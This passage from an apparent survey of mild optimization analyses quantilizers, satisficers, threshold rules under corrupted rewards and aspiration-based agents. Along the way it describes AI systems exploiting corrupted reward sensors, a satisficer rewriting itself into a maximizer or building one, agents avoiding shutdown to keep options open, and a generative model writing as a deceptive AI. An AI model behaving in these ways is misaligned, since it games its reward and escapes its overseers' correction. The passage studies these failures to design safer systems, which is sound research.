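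One exception is when c is exactly zero, because the designers can then safely maximize over the actions that γ might take. Another is when γ gives the top-scoring action a substantial probability. Always taking that action may then be best, though this is the same as quantilizing with q equal to that probability.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on a related design, proposes setting how much the system optimizes based on a bound on how well its knowledge of the utility function generalizes. The system would then optimize less in unfamiliar situations. Because the operator would no longer choose the fraction, this could answer Demski and Garrabrant's objection that an operator will keep adjusting it until something fails.

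The choice of q would then depend on an estimate of c, and underestimating c is more serious than overestimating it. Suppose designers with normal scores assume that c is 0.01 and choose the corresponding q. If c is really 0.001, they guarantee 2.28 when they could have guaranteed 2.72. If c is really 0.1, their worst case is about −1.5, when a better choice would have guaranteed 0.90. Designers who are unsure should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

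### Jermyn's objection

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post by Adam Jermyn, argues that quantilizing over a model increases danger to the same extent that it increases power. Jermyn considers a generative model, such as a language model trained on human text, that is asked to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. With one sample, the system is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under γ.

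The operator can then draw many samples and keep the best. In Jermyn's example, the model might write as a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or as a living biologist on the best day of their life. More capable people can do more harm, for instance by inventing a useful technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. As the samples become less typical, the model may also write as something nonhuman, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and well-meaning biologist. Jermyn concludes that the method is probably nearly as safe as a person but not much more powerful than one.

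This is correct as a claim about guarantees, since the ceilings on success and catastrophe both rise by the factor 1/q. It holds for actual danger only if catastrophic actions are common among high-scoring ones. Jermyn's biologist examples give a reason to believe that they are, because the abilities that produce an excellent plan may also produce a very harmful one, but the examples do not show that usefulness and danger must rise together. For example, checking a list of proofs and keeping the valid ones makes the output far more useful without any obvious increase in danger.

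The theorem limits the probability of the deceptive AI's plans, as it does for any other rare disaster. But Jermyn also considers an operator who asks the model for an "extremely capable" person. That request replaces γ with another distribution, whose average hidden cost may be higher, so the old value of c no longer applies.

Jermyn's other objection concerns the number of samples required. Selecting from the top fraction q supplies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the range of outcomes, and takes about 1/q samples. Each further bit doubles the number of samples, so ten bits take about a thousand and twenty bits about a million. Jermyn expects that training larger models for longer would be a more efficient way to gain capability.

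Ten bits can still turn a one-in-a-thousand success into a near certainty. Developers may also be able to avoid repeating the sampling. A commenter on the post suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the sampling happens only during training. But the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the theorem would not cover it. A reply in the comments of a newsletter from Forethought, a research organization, lists how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

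The same commenter thought Jermyn was making the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without a trusted distribution, not safer than the distribution itself. This is a fair correction. A quantilizer could be a good choice for someone who would otherwise build a maximizer, but a poor one for someone who could make do with imitation. The commenter also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than whether the training data are safe.

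Another commenter proposed making the change gradually by training the model on its own outputs, so that the work it produces when imitating a pretty good biologist would slowly improve. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer, and Jermyn thought it plausible that there is a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

The density ratio gives some support to Jermyn here. Suppose the developers train the model on the better half of its own outputs ten times in a row, and each time it learns to reproduce them exactly. It then samples from the top 1/1,024 of the original γ, with a cost bound of 1,024c, just as if they had quantilized once with that fraction. If inexact reproduction leads the model to produce plans that γ never would, the bound no longer applies.

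### The comparison with a few bits of output

One critic also uses the figure of log₂(1/q) bits to argue against quantilizers, claiming that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to that many bits. The critic says that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was generally dissatisfied with the idea, and concludes that quantilizers should be unsatisfactory too.

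The claimed equivalence has two halves, each allowing a small constant number of extra bits, *k*. The number of output bits is *n*.

A quantilizer can match the limited optimizer if γ chooses the best strategy describable in *n* bits with a probability of at least 1 in 2^(*n*+*k*). When q equals 1 in 2^(*n*+*k*), the quantilizer does at least as well as that strategy, because the strategy alone has enough probability to fill the top fraction, and only strategies that score at least as high can displace it.

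For the converse, suppose a short program uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw a long list of strategies from γ. Anyone who has the program can reconstruct the list. About one entry in 2^*n* belongs to the top 1/2^*n* of γ, so a list several times longer than 2^*n* almost certainly contains one. The optimizer finds such an entry and outputs its position in the list, which takes a few more than *n* bits.

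The second half works for any γ that a short program can sample from, or that the designers supply to the system. The first half requires γ to give every short description a reasonable probability. This is roughly true if γ generates computer programs by coin flips, since a particular string of *n* bits then has probability 1/2^*n*, but it is generally false if γ represents what a person would do.

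For example, a four-character command that deletes every file in a folder takes 32 bits. An optimizer that may output any 32 bits can issue this command whenever doing so scores well. The critic treats a quantilizer with q = 1/2³² as equivalent to that optimizer. But if a careful person in the same position would type the command one time in a trillion, the quantilizer issues it with a probability of at most about 0.4%.

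The number of bits needed also depends on the choice of γ. If γ moves a household robot's motors at random, almost no sequence of movements produces a cup of coffee, so q must be tiny for the robot to succeed. If γ instead imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, q = 0.25, or two bits, is enough to succeed every time, provided that the proxy recognizes success.

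More accurately, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that must choose from a list of roughly 1/q proposals drawn from γ. The number of bits measures the length of the list, but how dangerous the choice can be depends on which proposals are on the list, and therefore on γ. So dissatisfaction with narrow output channels is not enough reason to reject quantilizers in general, although it is a good reason to reject one whose γ generates random strings of bits.

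Even the corrected equivalence concerns only the outputs. A perfect optimizer confined to two bits might affect the world in some other way, for example by interfering with the memory of the computer it runs on. A system that draws samples, scores them with a simple program and discards most of them contains no such optimizer. The theorem doesn't distinguish the two designs because it treats the chosen action as the system's only effect.

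### Targeted impact

Taylor's quantilizer paper proposes targeted impact as a way to avoid the proportional cost. According to MIRI's summary, the designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. They may then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization for the cost.

Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from. It seemed to him that the targeted impact section of Taylor's paper ends with the same condition as the section before it, and so produces the same quantilizer. He said he was probably missing something and asked readers for a clearer explanation.

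Both positions make sense on one reading. Suppose a system designs medicines, and its designers want large effects on health and very little effect on computer networks. If they are confident that the proxy counts everything important about health, the only hidden cost is damage to the networks. The average hidden cost under γ may then be much smaller than if they distrusted the proxy everywhere. The system behaves exactly as before for a given q, which would explain what Jermyn noticed, but the designers can prove a better bound or choose a smaller q for the same bound.

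On this reading the factor 1/q remains, and the improvement comes entirely from a lower c. To remove the factor, the designers would need to know how hidden cost is related to the score. For instance, if the two are statistically independent under γ, selecting high scores doesn't select for hidden cost, so the expected cost is the same at every q. Independence is a much stronger assumption than a low average cost.

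A quantilizer can also use a restricted domain by testing actions for their effects on it before ranking them. Suppose half of the actions drawn from γ pass a test for low impact on computer networks, and those actions account for 1% of γ's average hidden cost. Quantilizing among them makes each one at most 2/q times as likely as under γ. The cost bound is therefore 0.02c/q, one-fiftieth of the original.

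The test doesn't have to be perfect, because a quantilizer can make actions that fool it at most 2/q times as likely as γ does, whereas a maximizer would search for the action that fools it best. The designers need evidence about how much cost the test misses on draws from γ, and they can't get it by running the same test again.

Testing can also remove actions that the designers want. If only 1% of the successful actions pass, along with 1% of the hidden cost, the success-to-catastrophe ratio does not change. If half of the successful actions pass, with the same 1% of the hidden cost, the ratio improves by a factor of 50. In the earlier example, where certain success came with a catastrophe bound of one in a million, the bound would fall to one in 50 million.

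## Satisficers and other threshold rules

The operator of a satisficer sets the score that counts as good enough, whereas the operator of a quantilizer sets a fraction of the base distribution and accepts whatever score results. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficer" in the 1950s to describe how people who can't compare every option settle for one that is good enough. As a design for AI, satisficing looks like the simplest kind of mild optimization because a system that stops at "good enough" doesn't need to search for strange ways of scoring higher, though the rule doesn't steer it away from them either.

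### Why a threshold gives no cost bound

A satisficer with threshold *t* may take any action with U(*a*) ≥ *t*, and the hidden cost depends on which one it takes. A maximizer meets every threshold that any action can meet, so it also counts as a satisficer. A cost bound for all satisficers would therefore also have to hold for maximizers.

In the earlier example, 90% of the plans under γ score 1, 9% score 3, 0.9% score 5 and 0.1% score 100. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 might choose only among the plans that score 100. Those plans would then be 1,000 times as likely as under γ, and the cost would be guaranteed only to stay at or below 1,000c. If the satisficer invents a plan that γ would never produce, there is no guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 1 doesn't help, because it admits more plans and excludes none of the dangerous ones.

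In practice, a satisficer's choice depends on its search order. Suppose it draws actions from γ and takes the first that reaches the threshold. If each draw reaches it with probability p, the system is a quantilizer with q = p, and its expected hidden cost is at most c/p. No rule that always meets the threshold has a better guarantee, just as no rule beats a quantilizer's guarantee at a given chance of success.

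With a threshold of 3, p is 0.1 and the bound is 10c. Unlike with an ordinary quantilizer, the operator knows the minimum score in advance but may not know the bound, which depends on how often γ reaches the threshold. An operator who asks for a score that γ reaches one time in a million gets a bound of a million times c, perhaps without realizing it. Limiting the number of draws prevents this. If the system stops after 100 failed draws, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as under γ, whatever the threshold, except for whatever the system does when it stops.

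### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

Armstrong (2011) gave the best-known argument against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer has a target for *expected* utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it meets that target once it is 90% sure it has made ten. It doesn't need to make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

A satisficer that can modify itself may turn itself into a maximizer. Unlike a satisficer, a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so expected utility is at least as high after the change, except where others penalize maximizers. When a good plan is hard to work out and self-modification is easy, the easiest way to reach the target may be to become a maximizer, which then does the planning. Armstrong concluded that, without exceedingly well-programmed rules against becoming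 a maximizer, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that commits to a whole strategy at the start does not need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would still have to play as a maximizer does.

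Other commenters questioned the argument's scope. One asked why a satisficer that already expects to meet its target would bother to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, which is true but shows only that the rule permits the change. Another proposed capping the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Such a system would reject a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the expected number is 10. Armstrong answered that this system is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that it could still count its nine paperclips obsessively to be surer of having them.

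Forbidding self-modification would not solve this problem. Commenters noted that a satisficer could still build a separate maximizer, or a self-copying paperclip factory, which might keep running after the target was met. However, one commenter suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest requests to a bid for world power, which would provoke resistance.

The argument shows that becoming or building a maximizer is often an acceptable action for a satisficer, and occasionally the only one. It doesn't show how often a satisficer would do so, because the definition doesn't specify how a satisficer chooses among acceptable actions. *Satisficer*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists a 2015 follow-up by Armstrong, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

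According to MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If γ almost never hands a task to a maximizer, the cap on the density ratio keeps delegation rare unless q is tiny, even if delegating scores highest. The reply is weaker if γ imitates software engineers, who routinely hand problems to optimization programs.

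A satisficer can also come to maximize because its threshold moves. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The aspiration level nearly always moves to an average of its old value and the best average performance so far, but infinitely often it jumps to a fixed amount above that best performance. They prove that this decision-maker ends up choosing only options with the highest expected utility. Anyone who relies on a threshold to keep a system mild therefore has to control how the threshold changes.

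### Choosing at random among high-reward states

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a guarantee for a threshold rule that doesn't imitate people. Their agent moves among a finite set S of states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ only in corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets per step, averaged over the long run, than an agent that knows the true rewards.

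The rule has three steps:

1. Wander at random until every state has had at least one visit.
2. List the states with an observed reward of at least δ. Call this list S^δ.
3. Pick a state from the list, each with equal probability, then go there and stay.

Suppose at most m states are corrupt. In the worst case, all of them are on the list and have a true reward of zero. The agent avoids them with probability at least 1 − m/|S^δ|, where |S^δ| is the length of the list, and any other state on the list pays at least δ. Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step,

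regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − m/|S^δ|).

This result is closely related to the quantilizer's 1/q bound, with a uniform distribution over states in place of γ. The observed reward overstates the true reward by at most 1, in at most m states, so the average hidden cost over all states is at most m/|S|. The rule makes each state in S^δ more likely than under the uniform distribution by a factor of |S|/|S^δ|, which raises the bound on expected cost by the same factor, to m/|S^δ|.

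To choose δ, Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least half of them pay at least 1/2, for instance. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. Raising δ increases what an honest state on the list pays, but it shortens the list and so leaves more room for corrupt states. The bound is lowest at δ = 1 − √(m/|S|), where it becomes

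regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of the states are then on the list, at most about 3.2% of those are corrupt, and the regret is at most about 0.06. The regret bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

(The proof applies the assumption about plentiful reward, which concerns true rewards, to observed ones. A corrupt state might look worse than it is and so drop off the list. The final bound survives, because a good state that drops off does less damage than a bad one that gets on.)

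Maximizers can do far worse under the same assumptions. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has regret 1 − 1/|S|, close to the worst possible. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward does equally badly, because it can't tell which states are corrupt and still settles on one state, which may be corrupt. Randomizing helps because the states a maximizer chooses tend to be the ones with errors. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomizing would not help. In the paper's boat-racing example, an agent scored about 20% more by circling in a lagoon than it could by winning. A threshold 20% below the top score would admit a wide range of winning strategies.

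The assumptions are demanding. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and to stay in any state it likes, which Everitt and colleagues concede is typically false outside toy problems. Regret is a long-run average, so the initial exploration does not affect it, even though the agent passes through every corrupt state along the way. That is harmless if the worst state only gives zero reward for a while, but not if one visit could cause a disaster.

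The guarantee also depends on how the designers count states, because it assumes that few states are corrupt. If the robot chooses uniformly from a list of 32 states and the shower is one of them, it ends up there about 3% of the time. If the designers instead describe the shower as 1,000 states, one for each water temperature, the robot ends up there about 97% of the time. Splitting states this way does not harm a quantilizer whose γ comes from recorded behaviour, as in the share purchase example.

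Ordinary randomness in reinforcement learning doesn't provide the same protection. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one, while a softmax agent gives higher-valued actions more probability. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward slightly below 1, and 99 others lead to a single corrupt state whose reward appears to be 1 but is actually 0. Both agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because it has the higher observed reward and most random actions lead there. The threshold rule chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it picks the honest state half the time.

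### When the agent can't stay put

Most agents have to keep moving, so they must choose among policies. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies can fail, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore examine which states each policy gets its reward from. A group of *k* states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/*k* to the policy's average observed reward. For example, if a policy cycles through four states with observed rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, the two states with reward 1 each contribute 1/4 to the average, so they support the policy at level 1/2.

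The agent gathers as many states as it can into groups that don't overlap, each supporting some policy at level δ. It picks one of these states at random and follows the policy that the state's group supports. The regret bound is again 1 − δ(1 − m/|S^δ|), where S^δ is now the set of all states in the groups. The theorem requires that the agent's starting state does not affect how often a policy visits each state in the long run, but it no longer requires plentiful reward or the ability to stay in one state.

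The resulting bound is much weaker. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states gets only a little from each, so suitable groups may exist only for small δ. With δ = 0.1, the regret bound is at least 0.9 even if no state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also call the procedure impractical, since the agent must estimate the value of every fixed policy. They propose randomization for cases in which the agent lacks feedback rich enough to cross-check its rewards.

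### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tried the simpler rule on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the rule with ε-greedy and softmax versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

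The table gives the average true reward ± the standard deviation across runs. The last row is the average that an even choice among the corrupt and goal tiles would produce.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Threshold rule, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
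| Threshold rule, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Threshold rule, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The threshold rule earned much more true reward in nearly every setting. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent settles permanently on one tile. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, a run should end with a true reward close to 0.9 four times in five and close to 0 otherwise. Randomizing protects the average across runs, but doesn't help in a run where the agent settles on the corrupt tile.

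The results with one goal tile don't fit the theory. All three values of δ admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so they should all give a true reward of about 0.45. The averages of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be due to chance over 100 runs, and they fall short of the theorem's minimum true rewards for those settings, 0.25 and 0.4. The agent in these runs evidently did not choose evenly between the two tiles. Everitt and colleagues note that the best δ varies with the number of goal tiles but don't explain why. The experiment illustrates how a threshold can help, but it is poor evidence that a working agent achieves the guarantee.

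### Retargetable rules and power-seeking

Armstrong's argument is about a satisficer that changes or delegates its decision-making. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) raises a concern that applies even to a satisficer that does neither. He proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. He then extends the result from optimal agents to a wide class of *retargetable* decision-making procedures. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

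For example, suppose a satisficer chooses with equal probability among outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. It can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and bring about any of nine others. Consider every way of assigning a given set of ten utility scores to these outcomes. If only one score reaches the threshold, it belongs to shutdown in a tenth of the assignments, and the system avoids shutdown in the rest. If two or more scores reach it, at least half of the system's probability goes to outcomes in which it stays on. The system therefore favours shutdown in at most a tenth of the assignments. With 99 other outcomes, the share would be at most a hundredth. This matches Turner's finding that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

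The theorem counts possible settings, but developers choose and train for particular ones. To conclude that a particular system will probably behave as it would under most utility functions, we need a reason to think its goals are typical of the possible ones. Turner thinks the danger is real because he expects most goals to conflict with human ones, but that is a further judgement about how AI systems acquire goals. Staying on is also not harmful in itself.

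The tendency also depends on the selection rule. If eight of the ten outcomes are acceptable, a satisficer choosing evenly among them would shut down 10% of the time, averaged over all the assignments. A satisficer that chooses shutdown whenever it is acceptable would shut down in 80% of the assignments.

How often a quantilizer avoids shutdown depends on γ. If γ is uniform over the ten outcomes and q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes the highest-scoring outcome and avoids shutdown in nine out of ten assignments. If γ is modeled on people who accept shutdown 99.9% of the time, a quantilizer with the same q avoids it at most 1% of the time under every utility function. The cap on the density ratio limits how far anyone can retarget the system, whether for good or bad purposes.

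### Aiming for an expected value

A satisficer told to buy at least ten apples may buy ten thousand. An aspiration-based agent aims for a given expected value, or a range of them, so its target can also have an upper limit. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) began a series of posts on such agents from the SatisfIA project. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal version, which also covers several quantities at once, as in an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each.

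For a single quantity, the method first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can reach from each state and after each action. At every step, the agent picks a candidate action by any method and assigns that action a target within its range. If this target differs from the agent's current one, the agent also picks an action whose target differs in the opposite direction, then chooses between the two at random.

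Suppose the current target is 5. The candidate action can lead to anything from 6 to 9, so its target becomes 6. Another action can lead to anything from 1 to 3, so its target becomes 3. The agent takes the candidate with probability 2/3 and the other action with probability 1/3, which gives an expected total of 5. After acting, it translates the chosen action's target into one for the new state and repeats the process.

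Dima and colleagues prove that, in finite environments where the agent never returns to a state it has left, the expected totals fall within the specified set whenever some policy can achieve this. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the environment is correct. With several quantities, the agent also needs a few reference policies that span the target. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find these policies, but their simulations suggest that the time grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. An agent with only a minimum target starts out as a satisficer, but its later targets may acquire upper limits, so it avoids maximization in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

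The theorem guarantees only the expected total and does not bound hidden cost. A heating system with a target of 20 degrees could meet it on average by tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 40 degrees. Even in the example above, an agent that takes the candidate action and gets a target of 6 must then *minimize* its total, because 6 is the lowest total it can reach.

The four kinds of plan show how much room an expected value leaves. All of these rules have an expected proxy utility of 3:

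| Way of averaging 3 | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|
| Quantilize with q = 0.1575 | 6.3c |
| Draw only from plans that score 3 | 11.1c |
| Mix plans that score 1 with plans that score 100 | 20.2c |

No rule that achieves that average has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's bound is also tighter than the 10c bound for a rule whose every action must score at least 3, because a requirement on the average is easier to satisfy. But an aspiration of 3 permits all three rules, along with others that have no guarantee because they use plans γ would never produce.

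Designers can put some harms directly into the target. Dima and colleagues let a quantity record whether a particular event happens, so an instruction can require the event's probability to stay below, say, 1%. If the model is right, the theorem guarantees this limit, but it doesn't cover harms the designers didn't list.

For those harms, Dima and colleagues rely on the freedom that remains in choosing candidate actions. They suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy learned from people and that keep "disordering potential" low, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. They recommend using such measures to adjust the probabilities of a random choice, because minimizing them outright would reintroduce hard optimization. They also consider choosing randomly among adequate actions a useful precaution in itself, because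 a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. These heuristics are sensible, but the paper proves no safety bound for them.

### Does a safe satisficer have to act like a person?

For a satisficer that draws its actions from γ, the cost bound is lowest when people usually meet the threshold. The bound is 1.25c if they meet it 80% of the time and 1,000c if they meet it one time in a thousand. This could suggest that satisficers are safe only when they behave much like people.

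However, even if people nearly always meet a threshold, a satisficer may meet it in a way that no person would. The low bound comes from drawing actions from γ, and without that step the threshold guarantees nothing, however low it is.

A satisficer doesn't strictly need to resemble people either. The agent of Everitt and colleagues picks uniformly from a list of states, which no person would do, and it has a guarantee as long as corrupt states are rare among the good ones. A satisficer does need a constraint on how it chooses among acceptable options. If the designers know only an average hidden cost, this constraint has to be a cap on the density ratio, relative to a distribution whose average they have reason to trust. Human behaviour is a natural candidate because it has a track record, whereas a uniform distribution over states has one only if somebody has checked how many of the states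 are corrupt.

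## The base distribution: where it comes from and whether it is safe

Every cost bound so far is a multiple of c, the average hidden cost of the base distribution γ. If γ causes a catastrophe 2% of the time, the bound on the probability of catastrophe for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 200%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem can't make an unsafe γ safe, and it gives no way to determine c.

Designers could estimate c by observing draws from γ. If they see no catastrophe in *n* independent draws, they can be 95% confident that the probability per draw is below about 3/*n*. To keep the catastrophe bound at one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, they need c to be at most one in a million, which takes about three million draws without a catastrophe. Observation helps less when rare harms can be enormous. An outcome with a harm of a trillion and a probability of one in a billion adds 1,000 to the average,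 but will probably never be observed. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* noted that the guarantee disappears if hidden harms have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The guarantee only requires the average harm to be finite, but a record of ordinary length can't establish that either.

Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* offers a reason to trust γ without counting. A teacher who writes a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for frequent mistakes, but a teacher could easily forget to penalize one that a person makes once in 10,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make that mistake once in 100.

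### What each source puts in the rare part

Demski and Garrabrant leave open where trusted distributions come from. The usual candidates typically produce similar actions and differ mainly in their rare ones, which are the actions a quantilizer with a small q samples.

The most direct candidate is a record of what people did. Its highest-scoring 1% contains skilled work and strokes of luck, but also frauds, typing errors that happened to raise the score, and shortcuts that score well because the proxy doesn't measure what they skip. The record is also finite. If it holds 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 repeats the one with the highest score.

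A model that learns to imitate people can supply actions for situations that the record doesn't cover. The actions it considers unlikely include those that people rarely take, plus some that no person would take but that the model hasn't learned to rule out. A very accurate model may predict with near certainty what the person will do, in which case the top tenth of its distribution consists mostly of that same action. People often miss a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they rejected it, so one suggested remedy is to ask the model what the person would do if the options came in a different order, or if the room were slightly warmer, and pool the answers. Such a change can distort a decision that depends on it, as a warmer room would if the person were choosing whether to wear a jacket.

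In Jermyn's example, a language model asked to write as a good person may instead write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, since that fits the prompt equally well. Jermyn thought it hard to get the intended character reliably, though perhaps possible for characters common in the training text. A commenter pointed out that if the training data include scores, as recorded video game play does, developers can ask directly for behaviour that scores in the top 5%.

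The base distribution could also be defined without modeling people. One proposal gives an action a higher probability the less impact it has, as judged by a formal measure. Safety then depends entirely on whether that measure can be trusted.

### When high scores mostly mean harm

Even a γ with a low average cost can be bad to quantilize. Stuart Armstrong's "Thoughts on Quantilizers" (June 2017, according to LessWrong's *Mild optimization* listing) describes several ways this can happen. An example with invented numbers shows them.

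Suppose 0.1% of the plans under γ are exploits, with a proxy utility of 20 and a hidden cost of 50. Another 1% are good plans that score 10, and the rest score 1. None of these other plans has a hidden cost. A second γ has the same exploits but no good plans, so the other 99.9% of its plans score 1. The average hidden cost is 0.05 in both cases.

| q | Expected true value with good plans | Expected true value without them |
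|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 0.011 | 6.36 | −1.82 |
| 0.001 | −30 | −30 |

With the first γ, the operator can set q too high or too low. At q = 0.5 the quantilizer admits so many mediocre plans that it barely improves on imitation, and at q = 0.001 it chooses only exploits. A good setting lies in between. With the second γ, no such setting exists, because the only way to score well is to do harm, so every reduction in q makes the outcome worse. Armstrong attributed this failure mainly to the proxy. It could equally be attributed to γ, since adding good plans to γ is enough to make quantilizing worthwhile.

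Armstrong also considered a rule that chooses at random among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. This rule avoids mediocre plans but is more likely to leave only exploits to choose from, as any margin under 50% does in this example.

His more promising idea was to arrange the situation so that a safe way to score well exists. The designers might ask for one paperclip, cap the utility at one, and leave the system some steel, a means of melting it and a pair of manipulator arms. If one safe plan reaches the cap, many similar plans probably do too, so the top fraction can be large and still score well. The designers have to foresee the safe plan themselves, which is easy for a paperclip but much harder for a task that people don't know how to do.

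### Actions that are safe because few people take them

The cost bound treats the hidden cost of an action as fixed, but for some actions the cost depends on how many others do the same thing.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, and on an ordinary day one in 10,000 of them withdraws all their savings. The bank easily pays these 100 people, so full withdrawals appear harmless in the record. Now suppose every customer has an assistant that quantilizes over customer behaviour with q = 0.001. Each assistant can make a full withdrawal up to 1,000 times as likely. If the assistants share a proxy that favours withdrawing on the same day, about 100,000 customers ask for their money at once, and the bank may fail. The bound fails even though every assistant stays within its cap, because c was based on conditions in which almost nobody withdrew.

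Designers can make the theorem apply again by treating all the customers' choices as one joint action. If customers decide independently under γ, the chance of a day with 100,000 full withdrawals is negligible, and it stays negligible even when multiplied by 1,000. But this requires a single system to choose for everybody. Designers who sell separate assistants instead need evidence about how costs change when the behaviour spreads.

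### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a guarantee about a person can carry over to a learned imitator of that person if the imitator can ask the person to choose for it. They call this person the demonstrator.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

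Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 50%, 45% and 40%, and action B the rest. The minimums are 40% for A and 50% for B, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the first model is correct, the demonstrator picks B on half of those occasions, which raises B's total probability to 55%, or 1.1 times the demonstrator's 50%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ and the correct model is plausible, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. A quantilizer that used this imitator as γ for a single decision would therefore have an expected cost of at most (1 + θ)/q times the demonstrator's.

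Let *w* be the prior weight of the correct model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it remains plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. They also show that if there are N possible actions, the cubes of the asking probabilities have an expected sum over all time of at most

N(24/*w* + 12)/α³.

Since this is finite, requests for help become rarer, although they may never stop.

The final theorem covers whole sequences of events. If something is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, and an event that the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible as long as the correct model stays plausible. However, the bound shrinks very slowly, as a power of the *logarithm* of the event's probability under the demonstrator. With two actions, *w* = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the theorem guarantees nothing unless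 that probability is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

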